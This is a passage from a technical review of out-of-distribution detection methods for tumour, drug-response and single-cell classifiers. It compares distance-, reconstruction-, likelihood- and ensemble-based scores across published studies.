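Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class would be worse, because about 14 samples vary in at most 13 directions, which leaves the matrix without an inverse. Developers can instead mix C with a simpler matrix, a technique called shrinkage. Mixing C equally with the identity matrix would narrow the estimated variances here to between about 0.5 and 2.1. Developers can also use a shorter embedding, but this may lose the directions in which an unknown tumour differs.

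### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single cloud. If colon tumours form two clusters, their average lies in the gap between them, and an unfamiliar sample in that gap looks typical. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this problem because they use no averages and no covariance matrix. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to length 1, u = z/‖z‖, and scores a new sample by its distance to the j-th nearest training sample:

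S(x) = ‖u − u₍ⱼ₎‖.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a simple way to set the threshold. The method computes the same distance for each of the n reference samples and sorts the results in ascending order. For a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the distance at position n(1 − α), which is the 790th for 832 samples and a rate of 5%. The reference samples should preferably be ones the network was not trained on, since training tends to pull the embeddings of the training samples together.

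Rare classes are a problem for this score. If a known tumour type has only three training samples, the fifth nearest neighbour of any new case must belong to another type. The detector may then flag a case that the classifier can diagnose correctly. A smaller j helps, but makes the score depend more on individual training samples, including mislabelled ones.

### One direction per class

A class can also be summarised by a single direction. Put the embeddings of its training samples in a matrix, one per row, and compute the first singular vector v_k, the direction that accounts for as much of their squared length as possible. If the embeddings all point roughly the same way, v_k points that way too. A natural score is the angle between a new embedding and the closest class direction:

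θ(x) = min over k of arccos(|v_k · z| / ‖z‖).

If the class direction is v_k = (1, 0), an embedding of (3, 0.3) is 6 degrees from it and (1, 1) is 45 degrees away. This method, a union of one-dimensional subspaces, estimates only 500 numbers per class for a 500-dimensional embedding, which is far more feasible with a dozen samples. It ignores the embedding's length, so (100, 10) gets the same score as (3, 0.3). It also ignores how much each class normally varies, though a class with widely spread embeddings needs a larger angle cutoff than a compact one.

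### Reconstruction error and normal tissue

Reconstruction methods compress a sample's representation z, rebuild it as ẑ and use the error, ‖z − ẑ‖², as the score. Reconstruction is accurate only for patterns that were common in training. The simplest version uses principal components, and the score is the squared length of the part of z that the chosen components leave out. z can be an embedding or the gene-expression profile itself, and using the profile requires no classifier or disease labels.

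Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Cancer as a Tissue Anomaly*, used this approach to detect cancer without training on cancer samples. For each of six tissues, they computed principal components from normal GTEx samples and set a threshold on the squared error. They then tested the detector on cancer and normal samples from TCGA.

| Tissue | Normal samples in training | AUROC | Normal samples passed | Cancers flagged |
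|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 115 | 0.97 | 92% | 94% |
| Lung | 313 | 0.96 | 90% | 91% |
| Breast | 89 | 0.90 | 78% | 97% |
| Thyroid | 318 | 0.89 | 79% | 93% |
| Prostate | 106 | 0.73 | 65% | 74% |
| Stomach | 192 | 0.55 | 33% | 97% |

The stomach detector had an accuracy of 91.5%, but flagging every sample would have been right 92% of the time, because there were 380 cancers and only 33 normal samples. The detector wrongly flagged two thirds of the normal samples.

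Batch effects are a likely reason. The training and test samples came from different collections, and the detector may have responded to that difference even though other researchers had adjusted the data to remove it. The normal TCGA tissue also came from beside tumours, so it may not have been entirely normal. Adding more GTEx samples improved the results up to a point.

Quinn and colleagues suggest training the detector on groups other than normal tissue, such as benign tumours, so that an anomaly might indicate malignancy. They do not propose using it to tell cancer from normal tissue, which a pathologist can do under a microscope. For a classifier of tumour types, the equivalent would be a detector trained on all the known types. It would have to treat much more variation as normal, which could make an unknown type harder to detect.

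### When a likelihood misleads

A generative model estimates the probability or probability density, p(x), of a whole input x. Flagging inputs with a low likelihood can miss unfamiliar ones, because an unfamiliar input can have a higher likelihood than a familiar one.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that a model's likelihood can be a poor OOD score for bacterial DNA. They trained a model on 250-letter DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and used sequences from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD data. The likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.626, because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C. This share varies widely between bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a class is new.

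Their remedy was to train a second, background model on sequences with random mutations, which destroy the finer patterns but keep much of the overall composition. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the background model and a low value suggests an OOD sequence. What both models capture equally well cancels out. AUROC rose to 0.755, compared with 0.634 for the highest probability of a classifier and 0.695 for an average of 20 classifiers. Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.525.

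Gene expression can produce the same kind of error. In the earlier example of 5,000 independent genes, an ordinary profile has a squared distance of about 5,000 from the average. Under a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half that distance, so it is about 2,500 below the constant. If a faulty measurement halves every gene's deviation from the average, the squared distance falls to about 1,250 and the log-likelihood is only about 625 below the constant. The faulty profile then has a far higher likelihood than any real patient's sample, so a detector that flags only low values would miss it. Flagging unusually high values as well would catch this fault, but not a profile in which a familiar source of variation cancels out an unfamiliar one.

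### Sarcomas against brain tumours

In October 2026, Alom and colleagues compared five of these scores on DNA methylation data from tumours. Laboratories measure methylation as the share of DNA copies marked at a given position. The data covered 1,086 sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) in 65 classes and 2,801 brain tumours in 91 classes.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on 832 sarcomas and treated the brain tumours as OOD. They set aside six classes that occurred in both collections. The network passed 50,000 selected methylation values through progressively smaller layers, one of which produced a 500-number embedding. They then reversed the roles, training on 2,204 brain tumours. The table gives AUROC and the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the OOD tumours.

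| Score | Sarcomas known: AUROC | False positives | Brain tumours known: AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per class | 0.975 | 7% | 0.957 | 13% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.974 | 8% | 0.951 | 21% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.931 | 32% | 0.854 | 60% |
| Squared distance to the average | 0.905 | 38% | 0.854 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 47% | 0.843 | 61% |

The top two scores are practically tied on sarcomas. Their false positive rates are consistent with 17 of 245 and 10 of 129 held-out sarcomas, so a different result on one or two tumours could reverse the order. When brain tumours were the known group, the class directions had a clearer advantage in false positives.

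The paper reports two different AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance on sarcomas, 0.607 in the text and 0.910 in a table. It also reports a detection error of 0.26, which is the lowest average of the false positive and false negative rates at any threshold. The true positive rate can therefore never exceed the false positive rate by more than 0.48, which limits AUROC to 0.5 + 0.48 − 0.48²/2, or about 0.86, and rules out 0.910. By the same calculation, the AUROC of 0.843 for brain tumours is too high for its reported detection error of 0.33. Mahalanobis distance did badly in both experiments, but these figures don't show exactly how badly.

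Alom and colleagues attribute the false positives to unreliable covariance estimates. That is plausible for the sarcoma data, which had few samples, but false positives were even more common with the larger brain collection. Normalising the embeddings cut the false-positive rate on the brain data from 61% to 19%, with an AUROC of 0.956, but in the sarcoma experiment the rate was still 55% after normalisation. Sample size may therefore be only part of the problem.

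Reconstruction used ridge regression to predict each embedding from itself, which shrinks the prediction most along directions where the training embeddings are small. If the training embeddings have a total squared length s² along a direction, the method fails to reconstruct a fraction α/(s² + α) of a new sample's deviation, where α is a constant, here 1. That fraction is 1% when s² = 99 and 100% when s² = 0. An unknown tumour that differs along a direction where the sarcomas already have a large s² would therefore leave almost no error.

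### The 33 clinical samples

The researchers also collected 33 clinical tumour samples that they knew were outside the training data and that a classifier in clinical use had misclassified. The classifier's confidence was above 90% for 14 of them, so a laboratory using a threshold of 0.9 would have reported those 14 incorrect results.

The class-direction score separated these clinical samples from held-out sarcomas with an AUROC of 0.973 for 27 samples on one version of the array and 0.980 for six on a newer version. At the thresholds that caught 95% of the clinical samples, it also flagged 9% and 4% of the sarcomas, respectively. With only six samples, catching 95% means catching all six, so one unusual tumour could change the second result considerably.

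This is useful evidence that an embedding can reveal errors that the classifier's confidence does not. But the in-distribution sarcomas came from the reference collection, not from the clinic that supplied the clinical samples. The clinical samples had a median score of about 0.82, higher than the brain tumours' 0.73, and differences between laboratories could have contributed to this higher score. Testing ordinary sarcomas from the clinic would show how often the detector gives false alarms on its samples.

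### Distant tumour groups and hard cases

Brain tumours and sarcomas mostly arise from different kinds of cell, so telling them apart is probably easier than noticing a new kind of sarcoma. In the main experiment, the sarcomas were also measured on a newer array than the brain tumours, so a detector could have separated the arrays instead of the diseases. Alom and colleagues report that 72 samples in the brain collection from tumour classes shared with the sarcoma collection received low scores, which would not have happened if the detector had recognised only the array. These samples still scored higher on average than the training sarcomas, so the array or laboratory may have had some effect.

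Research on other data shows that new classes tend to be harder to detect when they are similar to the training classes. Fort and colleagues note that detectors for a network trained on CIFAR-100 had reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on pictures of house numbers, but only about 0.85 on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles resemble the training classes. In the bacterial data, Ren and colleagues found that AUROC tended to increase with a class's genetic distance from the known classes (correlation 0.57).

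A better embedding can help detect new classes that resemble the known ones. Fort and colleagues first trained a larger network to fill in hidden letters in bacterial DNA, then trained it to classify the ten known classes. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.65 to 0.77 with the same formula. Adding examples of the new bacteria to the training data raised AUROC to 0.88, but those bacteria were then no longer unknown. *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding* excludes methods that need OOD examples because nobody can supply them in real use. A cancer laboratory could collect examples of some rare tumours, but not of a type that nobody has described.

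A harder test for the methylation study would be to remove one sarcoma class at a time, retrain the network on the other 64 and check whether the detector flags the missing class. All the tumours would come from the same collection and array, so technical differences between collections could not inflate the result. The clinical samples suggest that the detector would miss classes closely related to those it was trained on. According to Alom and colleagues, the clinical samples it accepted as familiar were close relatives of the known tumours, driven by similar genetic changes.

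The scores can be applied to gene expression unchanged because they need only an embedding, but their AUROCs may not carry over. DNA survives storage better than RNA, and methylation largely reflects a tumour's cell of origin, whereas gene expression can change within hours of a biopsy or days of a treatment. An expression detector therefore has to tolerate more harmless variation while still detecting new tumour types. *Evaluation of out-of-distribution detection methods for data shifts in single-cell transcriptomics* (Theunissen, Mortier et al., 2025) tests detectors directly on single-cell expression data.

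## Detection from disagreement between models

Each score in the previous section comes from a single trained network. Another approach is to train several models on the same data and flag a sample when their predictions differ widely.

Training penalises errors on the training samples, so the models end up with similar predictions for those samples, but it leaves many predictions for other samples undetermined. For example, if a gene's reading is 0 in every training sample, its weight in a linear model of drug response has no effect on the training loss and keeps its random starting value. If three models start with weights of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 for that gene, a reading of 4 in a new tumour changes their predictions by −1.2, 0.4 and 2.0.

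The models may still agree on an unfamiliar sample. Many developers use weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight towards zero unless the data support it. Here it would shrink all three weights to about 0, so the models would all ignore the gene and agree.

### Aleatoric and epistemic variance

Models can also be uncertain about familiar samples. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as measurement error, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data near the sample, so it is the kind that matters for OOD detection.

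An ensemble can separate the two if each of its M models predicts both a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². With μ̄ as the average of the means,

total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)².

The first term averages the noise that the models predict and estimates the aleatoric variance. The second measures how much their predictions differ and estimates the epistemic variance. In this invented example, three models predict a drug response for two tumours, with each model's variance in brackets.

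| | Familiar tumour | Unfamiliar tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 (0.30) | −0.5 (0.30) |
| Model 2 | 1.2 (0.25) | 1.2 (0.25) |
| Model 3 | 1.4 (0.35) | 2.9 (0.35) |
| Average prediction | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.03 | 1.93 |
| Total variance | 0.33 | 2.23 |

The average prediction and the aleatoric variance are the same for both tumours, so only the epistemic variance reveals the unfamiliar one.

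Classifiers use entropy in the same way. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, the average of the models' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. If three models all give two tumour types a probability of 0.5 each, the total is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If they give the first type 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the average is still 0.5, so the total is still 0.69, but 0.42 of that is epistemic.

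### Ensembles, dropout and random forests

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced this use of deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several networks, five by default, on the full training set, with different random starting weights and the samples in a different order. For a numerical prediction, training minimises

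½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but raises the first term, so the best value is large only where errors are large. Training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct training samples, made the results worse.

Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. Using more than five may add little, at least for ranking samples by uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the rankings from five networks and from ten.

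Monte Carlo dropout, the method behind the dropout network in the tumour-origin study, needs only one trained network. The variance between its repeated passes, each with random neurons switched off, is the epistemic estimate. For a single output computed from neurons with values h_i and weights w_i, it is

[r/(1 − r)] Σ w_i² h_i²,

where r is the share of neurons switched off. Nothing in this formula counts the training samples nearby, and raising r from 0.25 to 0.5 triples the variance for every sample. Saran and colleagues saw how much the setting matters on simulated DNA sequences. The median standard deviation was 0.0035 with a rate of 0.25 in all layers, 0.16 with a rate of 0.5, and 0.00002 with a rate of 0.25 in the last layer only. Accuracy was between 94% and 95% each time.

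A random forest already contains many models, so measuring the variance between its trees' predictions takes almost no extra computation. But each tree only compares readings with fixed thresholds. If the highest threshold for a gene is 5, each tree makes the same prediction for a reading of 60 as for a reading of 6, so the extreme reading causes no extra disagreement.

### Epistemic variance from a single model

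Some methods compute the epistemic part directly. Bayesian ridge regression is a linear model that keeps a whole distribution of plausible weights. Its predictive variance for a profile x is

xᵀ Σ x + 1/α,

where 1/α is the noise, assumed equal for all samples, and Σ = (λI + α XᵀX)⁻¹ is the remaining uncertainty about the weights. X holds the training profiles and λ sets how strongly the model favours small weights. Along a principal component where the training profiles have a total squared length s², moving one unit adds 1/(λ + αs²), which is small where s² is large.

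The calculation takes little compute, and it handles the silent gene correctly because a direction without training data keeps its full variance. However, the labels affect it only through α and λ, so it measures how unusual a profile is and doesn't show whether the linear model also predicts badly for ordinary profiles.

Evidential learning trains one network to output four numbers, γ, v, α and β. The prediction is γ, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by v, which acts like a count of similar training samples. For example, if α = 3 and β = 0.6, the aleatoric variance is 0.3. The epistemic variance is then 0.03 if v = 10 and 2 if v = 0.15.

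This takes a single pass, but training includes no unfamiliar profiles, so v is not guaranteed to be small for them. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) cites analyses showing that the size of the epistemic estimate depends heavily on a penalty term that the developer chooses. The estimates are therefore meaningful only relative to one another.

Posterior networks get their counts from the training data. The network turns a profile into an embedding and estimates the density of each class's training samples around it. It multiplies each density by the number of training samples in that class to get a count n_k, and the probability of class k is (n_k + 1) / Σ (n_j + 1). With three classes, counts of 97, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.98. If no training samples are nearby, all counts are 0, every class gets a probability of one third, and the low total count flags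 the sample.

Prediction again takes one pass, although the developer has to train the density estimates along with the classifier. The method fails if the network places an unfamiliar profile in a region crowded with training profiles, and it failed on lung data in the single-cell tests by Theunissen and colleagues.

### Drug response in 924 cell lines

In August 2026, Iversen, Renard and Baum compared seven models in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*. They used 292,165 measurements of 924 cell lines and 367 drugs from the public Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC) collection. Each model used the activity of 2,089 genes and a 128-digit code for the drug's chemical structure to predict the logarithm of the drug concentration that halves the cells' growth. The researchers divided the cell lines into five parts and held out each part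 in turn for testing, so no test cell line appeared in the training data with any drug.

Two of the models are single networks that estimate only aleatoric uncertainty. The Gaussian network predicts a mean and a variance, and the quantile network predicts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The Gaussian ensemble combines ten Gaussian networks. In the table, error is mean squared error, and the last column gives the median over drugs.

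| Model | Error, all pairs | Error, most confident tenth | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation within a drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Bayesian ridge | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Quantile network | 0.250 | 0.108 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian network | 0.237 | 0.077 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian ensemble | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
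| Evidential learning | 0.255 | 0.089 | 0.86 | 0.33 |

The ensemble's error fell by 64% when Iversen and colleagues kept only the most confident tenth of its predictions. The single Gaussian network did at least as well, so the improvement did not depend on disagreement between models. They also warn that selecting confident predictions may discard the cell lines that respond most strongly to a drug, which are the ones researchers hope to find.

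The correlation of 0.88 over all pairs mostly reflects differences between drugs. Within a typical drug, the ensemble's correlation was only 0.44. For comparison, Bayesian ridge adds separate contributions from the genes and the drug, so it ranks the cell lines in the same order for every drug. It still reached 0.32, and three of the neural networks reached only 0.33.

To test detection, the researchers first shifted every input in the test samples by the same amount, randomly up or down. The ensemble's epistemic variance and Bayesian ridge responded most to small shifts, and dropout responded less. The random forest hardly responded until the shift exceeded 0.4 standard deviations, as expected, since its trees split inputs at thresholds. Aleatoric estimates changed much less than epistemic ones.

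A random shift is a fairly easy test for a method like Bayesian ridge. About 740 training cell lines vary around their average in at most 739 of 2,089 directions, so roughly 65% of a random shift lies in directions where the training data show no variation. A real change of laboratory may instead follow the directions in which genes normally vary together.

The researchers then trained the models on a different collection, CTRPv2, with expression data from RNA sequencing, and tested them on three real distribution shifts. The tests included only cell lines or patients absent from training.

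- For GDSC drug responses paired with sequencing data from the same source as in training, the remaining differences were biological, and detection was weak (AUROC about 0.6).
- For cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, sequenced in another laboratory, all the models gave a warning.
- For GDSC cell lines measured on microarrays, every model detected the shift except the single Gaussian network.

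However, the paper contradicts itself on evidential learning. Its results section describes the Gaussian network as the only exception, but its discussion states that evidential learning failed to detect distribution shifts.

The shift between sequencing and microarray data is the easiest to detect, but it least needs a detector because a laboratory already knows which technology it used. The leukaemia test is closer to clinical use, but it changed both the laboratory and the kind of cell, so the result cannot show which change the models detected. In the GDSC test with sequencing data, the profiles contained little shift to detect. The drug responses came from a different screen, but any resulting change would be a concept shift, which cannot be detected from the profiles.

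A sample can have high total uncertainty without being OOD. Among the GDSC cell lines, the ensemble was most uncertain about leukaemias and lymphomas, which were well represented in training. The researchers suggest that this was due to noise or large differences between these cancers. A detector based on total variance could flag such samples even if the training data contained many of them.

### New donors and coronavirus genomes

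The genomics study by Saran and colleagues, also from August 2026, compared ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, then makes repeated predictions with weights drawn from those distributions. This doubles the number of parameters. The Bayesian networks also took longer to train and needed more tuning, and some runs never reached the accuracy of the other methods.

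One task was to classify bone-marrow cells into four types from single-cell expression data, after another model had compressed each profile to 20 numbers. The researchers held out five samples in turn, training on the other twelve each time. Accuracy on the held-out samples was between 97.7% and 99.8%, about the same as on a random split, and the median uncertainty did not rise.

According to the sample labels, only one of the five held-out samples came from a new donor, although Saran and colleagues describe this as a test on unseen donors. The 13 samples came from 10 donors, and the other four held-out samples each had another sample from the same donor in the training data. All three methods were about 99% accurate on the sample from the new donor. The compression model was also designed to remove differences between donors and sites. The result is reassuring about false alarms, but it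 can't show whether uncertainty rises when accuracy falls, because accuracy did not fall.

The ensemble was badly underconfident on these cells. On the random split with balanced classes, it was 99% accurate but its average confidence was 75%, so a rule that withheld predictions below 90% confidence would have withheld many correct ones.

The researchers also cut the number of young red blood cells in the training data from 2,673 to 587 and increased the numbers of other cell types. For cells predicted to be young red blood cells, the typical standard deviation rose about 50-fold with the Bayesian network and about 2-fold with the ensemble, but did not rise with dropout.

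For the coronavirus test, they trained networks on stretches of human RNA to predict which of three proteins binds to each stretch. They then applied the networks to eight coronavirus genomes. Because the inputs are RNA sequences rather than expression profiles, the results show only how the methods behave on another kind of biological data.

| Method | AUROC | Viral stretches caught at 5% false alarms |
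|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.89 | 40% |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.87 | 34% |
| Ensemble | 0.84 | 26% |

At this threshold every method missed most of the viral stretches, so an AUROC near 0.9 can be misleading. The test may also have measured whether a stretch contained a binding site rather than whether it was unfamiliar. Every human stretch contained a known binding site, but the researchers cut the viral stretches from whole genomes, and many may contain none. In a separate simulation, removing the binding patterns from DNA sequences greatly increased the uncertainty of all three methods. Human stretches without binding sites would have been a useful control.

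### Models that are wrong together

The main objection to this approach is that ensemble members share their training data and usually their design, so they can all make the same mistake. If three models predict responses of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and the true response is 3.0, the epistemic variance is 0.007, while the squared error of the average is 3.24.

Jiménez and colleagues trace the problem to the components of the expected error:

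expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance from the training sample + variance from random training choices.

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble differ only in random choices, such as their starting weights. Their disagreement therefore does not reflect any bias they share, or how much their predictions would change if they were trained on different patients.

They demonstrated both gaps with simulated data. They trained ten networks on a curve that oscillated quickly in one region, and all ten smoothed over the oscillations. The networks' epistemic variance there was low despite the large errors. Their aleatoric variance was too high, because a variance learned from a network's errors includes bias as well as noise. The researchers then trained networks on 20 fresh data sets with 10 random starts each, and the predictions varied more than those of the original ensemble. They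 recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

The missing variance may be a smaller problem than bias. Experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) suggest that random training choices contribute more variance than the choice of training samples does. That may not hold for a study of 70 patients, where replacing a few of them could change the model considerably. Measuring variance also does not reveal bias that all the models share. The ensemble in the study by MacDonald and colleagues was better calibrated on shifted samples, but it still made very confident predictions for the acral melanomas, probably because all its members were trained on the same tumour types.

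Disagreement may add little information beyond a single network's own uncertainty. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested ensembles of image classifiers on ordinary and shifted images of known classes. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images. But when the researchers compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same for ordinary and shifted images.

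In the drug-response results, by contrast, the ensemble detected the change to microarrays and the single Gaussian network did not. One possible reason is that a classifier's probabilities often spread out on difficult images, whereas nothing makes a Gaussian network predict higher variance on unfamiliar profiles. Iversen and colleagues also gave each member a different resample of the data, so their ensemble captured some of the variance that an ordinary one misses. In *Prediction of radiosensitivity and radiocurability using a novel supervised artificial neural network*, the spread of five networks' predictions correlated modestly with their error, at 0.40 and 0.63 in two cell-line collections.

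On this evidence, strong disagreement is a good reason to check a sample, but agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Adding members to the ensemble does not change this, because it only makes the estimate of the same disagreement more precise. Using stronger members can even reduce the disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty collapses when each member is itself an ensemble, and that something similar happens in wider networks. If ten networks vary independently, their average has a tenth of the variance of one network, so two such averages agree closely even where the individual networks do not.

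A more promising remedy is to give the models different data or different methods. *Cell-type annotation with accurate unseen cell-type identification using multiple references* presents mtANN, which trains networks on several reference collections and selects genes in eight ways for each collection. The popV software, used in *Sensitive detection of rare HIV-infected cells in the human brain*, labels each cell by a vote across eight algorithms and reports how many agree with the result.

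Even then, the models can make the same mistake. *The Single-Cell Pediatric Cancer Atlas* assigns a cell type only when at least two of three methods agree, and the methods use different references. But most of the public references available for two of the methods come from normal tissue, so those two could agree on a normal cell type for a tumour cell.

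## How detectors perform on new patients, protocols and tissues

Single-cell data are well suited to testing OOD detectors because one experiment yields thousands of labelled profiles. The usual task is automatic cell-type annotation, in which researchers train a classifier on a reference atlas (a large collection of cells that experts have already named) and use it to name the cells in a new data set. Engelmann, Hetzel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Atlas-Level Cell Type Transfer*, argued that these names need uncertainty estimates because profiles vary with the measurement technique and the laboratory. *Applications of AI to single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* puts the accuracy of most deep-learning annotators at about 80–90%, but warns that many developers obtained such figures by training and testing on different cells from the same data set.

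### Cells that the atlas lacks

A classifier can only choose among the cell types in its reference atlas, so it usually labels a cell of any other type as a similar one. *High-precision cell-type mapping and annotation of single-cell spatial transcriptomics with STAMapper* describes a test in which researchers removed astrocytes, a type of support cell in the brain, from the reference. The classifier then labeled the astrocytes as ependymal cells, which are also support cells. Its accuracy was 76.4%, and rose to 83.8% when the researchers let it label cells as unknown.

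Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *scSuperAnnotator*, compared ten annotators after removing alpha cells, which make the hormone glucagon, from a pancreas reference. One of the test data sets had 886 alpha cells. Five annotators left many of them unassigned:

| Annotator | Alpha cells unassigned | Other cells unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| CHETAH | 885 | 729 |
| scClassify | 863 | 109 |
| scmapcluster | 762 | 157 |
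| scmapcell | 570 | 128 |
| scPred | 218 | 21 |

The other five rarely left a cell unassigned, and they mislabeled most alpha cells. CHETAH left far fewer alpha cells unassigned in the other three test data sets.

scPred came first on the study's overall scores, even though it misnamed 668 of the 886 alpha cells here. The overall scores cover every cell, so an annotator can do well on them by naming the known types correctly. A laboratory worried about missing types has to look at the unassigned cells separately.

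### Six detectors and two targets

Theunissen and colleagues tested six detectors from image research: energy, LogitNorm, nearest neighbours, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and posterior networks. For the ensemble and dropout scores, they averaged the logits over several predictions and took the highest resulting probability, which does not directly measure disagreement between the predictions. For example, if two models give logits of (4, 0) and (2, 0), the average is (3, 0) and the top probability is 0.95, so the difference between the models barely affects the score.

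The researchers used three collections: immune cells, lung cells, and cells from people with and without chronic lung disease. In each, they held out one patient at a time. They also trained on one part of each collection and tested on a part with a different protocol, tissue or disease. 10X, Smart-seq and Drop-seq are methods for preparing and sequencing single cells.

| Training data | New data | New cells | Types absent from training |
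|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, 10X | Blood, Smart-seq | 1,022 | 0 of 10 |
| Blood, 10X | Bone marrow, 10X | 9,581 | 6 of 16 |
| Lung transplant tissue, 10X | Lung transplant tissue, Drop-seq | 9,701 | 1 of 11 |
| Lung transplant tissue, 10X | Lung biopsies, 10X | 10,033 | 3 of 10 |
| Lungs without chronic disease | Pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring) | 147,158 | 19 of 97 |
| Lungs without chronic disease | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 69,423 | 8 of 86 |

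Theunissen and colleagues measured detection against two targets. Under the first, a detector should flag only novel cell types, so a familiar T cell from bone marrow should pass. Under the second, it should flag every cell in the shifted data set, including that T cell. The second target makes sense when the shift is severe enough to make every prediction doubtful.

Suppose the test data contain 100 cells from the original source and 100 from a new source, and 40 of the new-source cells belong to novel types. A detector that gives those 40 cells a high score and all the others the same low score has an AUROC of 1 for detecting novel types. Its AUROC for detecting cells from the new source is only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

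A detector that recognises only the new source, and gives all 100 cells from that source the same high score, has an AUROC of 1 for the whole data set. Its AUROC for novel types is (100 + 30)/160 = 0.81, because each novel cell scores higher than the 100 original cells and ties with the 60 familiar cells from the new source, and each tie counts as half. A high AUROC for novel types can therefore come partly from recognising the laboratory or tissue.

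### Novel types in new tissue

The detectors found novel types well in new tissue. In bone marrow, energy did best with an AUROC of 0.915. In the lung biopsies, ensembles reached 0.96, energy 0.942 and LogitNorm 0.941. (The paper's energy formula omits the logarithm, but this does not change the order of the scores or the AUROC.)

Results were weaker in the disease data. Ensembles had the best AUROC for novel types in pulmonary fibrosis (0.756), and the energy score had the best in COPD (0.705).

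The researchers tried several network designs for each detector and reported the designs that performed best overall. If they chose those designs using the same tests they reported, the results are somewhat inflated.

Novel types that resemble known ones are harder to detect. *BASILISC* (2026) presents a model that predicts whether two cells belong to the same type, and tests it across batches, leaving out one type at a time. The model correctly matched 95% of same-type pairs from types in its training data and 82% from the unseen type. It could match cells of the unseen type because the training data contained a related type. Its uncertainty was higher for same-type pairs from the unseen type than for those from known types, but it separated the two groups with an average AUROC of only 0.63.

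### The protocol change that no detector flagged

In the tests of protocol changes, every cell in the new data set counted as out-of-distribution. The Energy method flagged the Drop-seq lung cells with an AUROC of 1.00, and most of the other methods also did well. No method reliably flagged the Smart-seq blood cells.

This was surprising because the blood data had the larger measured shift. Theunissen and colleagues measured shift on the first 100 principal components using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the cells of one data set would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The blood protocols were further apart than any other pair they compared in the immune and lung data.

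They suggest that the detectors use features the network learned for identifying cell types, and that these may be poorly suited to detecting a shift. Identifying cell types depends mainly on a limited set of marker genes, each characteristic of certain types. Protocols differ in how many genes they detect per cell, which changes the whole expression profile but can leave the markers intact.

Suppose a classifier uses only 20 marker genes out of 5,000. If a new protocol raises the expression of each of the other 4,980 by one standard deviation, every cell moves √4,980 ≈ 71 units, but the logits and the energy stay the same. If a new tissue instead changes only the 20 markers, by three standard deviations each, the cells move only √180 ≈ 13 units, but the classifier may mislabel them.

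This would explain why a new tissue reduced annotation accuracy more than a new protocol did, despite the smaller distance. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference: the classifier cannot correctly label cell types missing from its training data, and bone marrow had six such types while the Smart-seq data had none.

Intact markers cannot be the full explanation, however. Theunissen and colleagues found that protocol changes also severely reduced accuracy, so some of the information used to identify cell types must have changed. The shift may have made cells of one known type look more like another. The classifier would then confidently mislabel them, and a detector using the same features would not flag them.

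Other shifts that affect a whole data set can be less obvious than a new protocol, but comparing groups of cells can reveal them without using the classifier's features. *Quantifying distribution shifts in single-cell data with scXMatch* (Möller, Schnitzerlein and colleagues, 2026) pools two groups and pairs up the cells so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. With 100 cells in each group and no shift, about 50 of the 100 pairs should contain one cell from each group. If only 10 do, the groups differ.

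In eight of ten data sets, the evidence for a shift was stronger when the experimental treatment was stronger. The test doesn't measure whether the classifier still labels cells correctly, so even a clear shift may not reduce its accuracy.

### New patients

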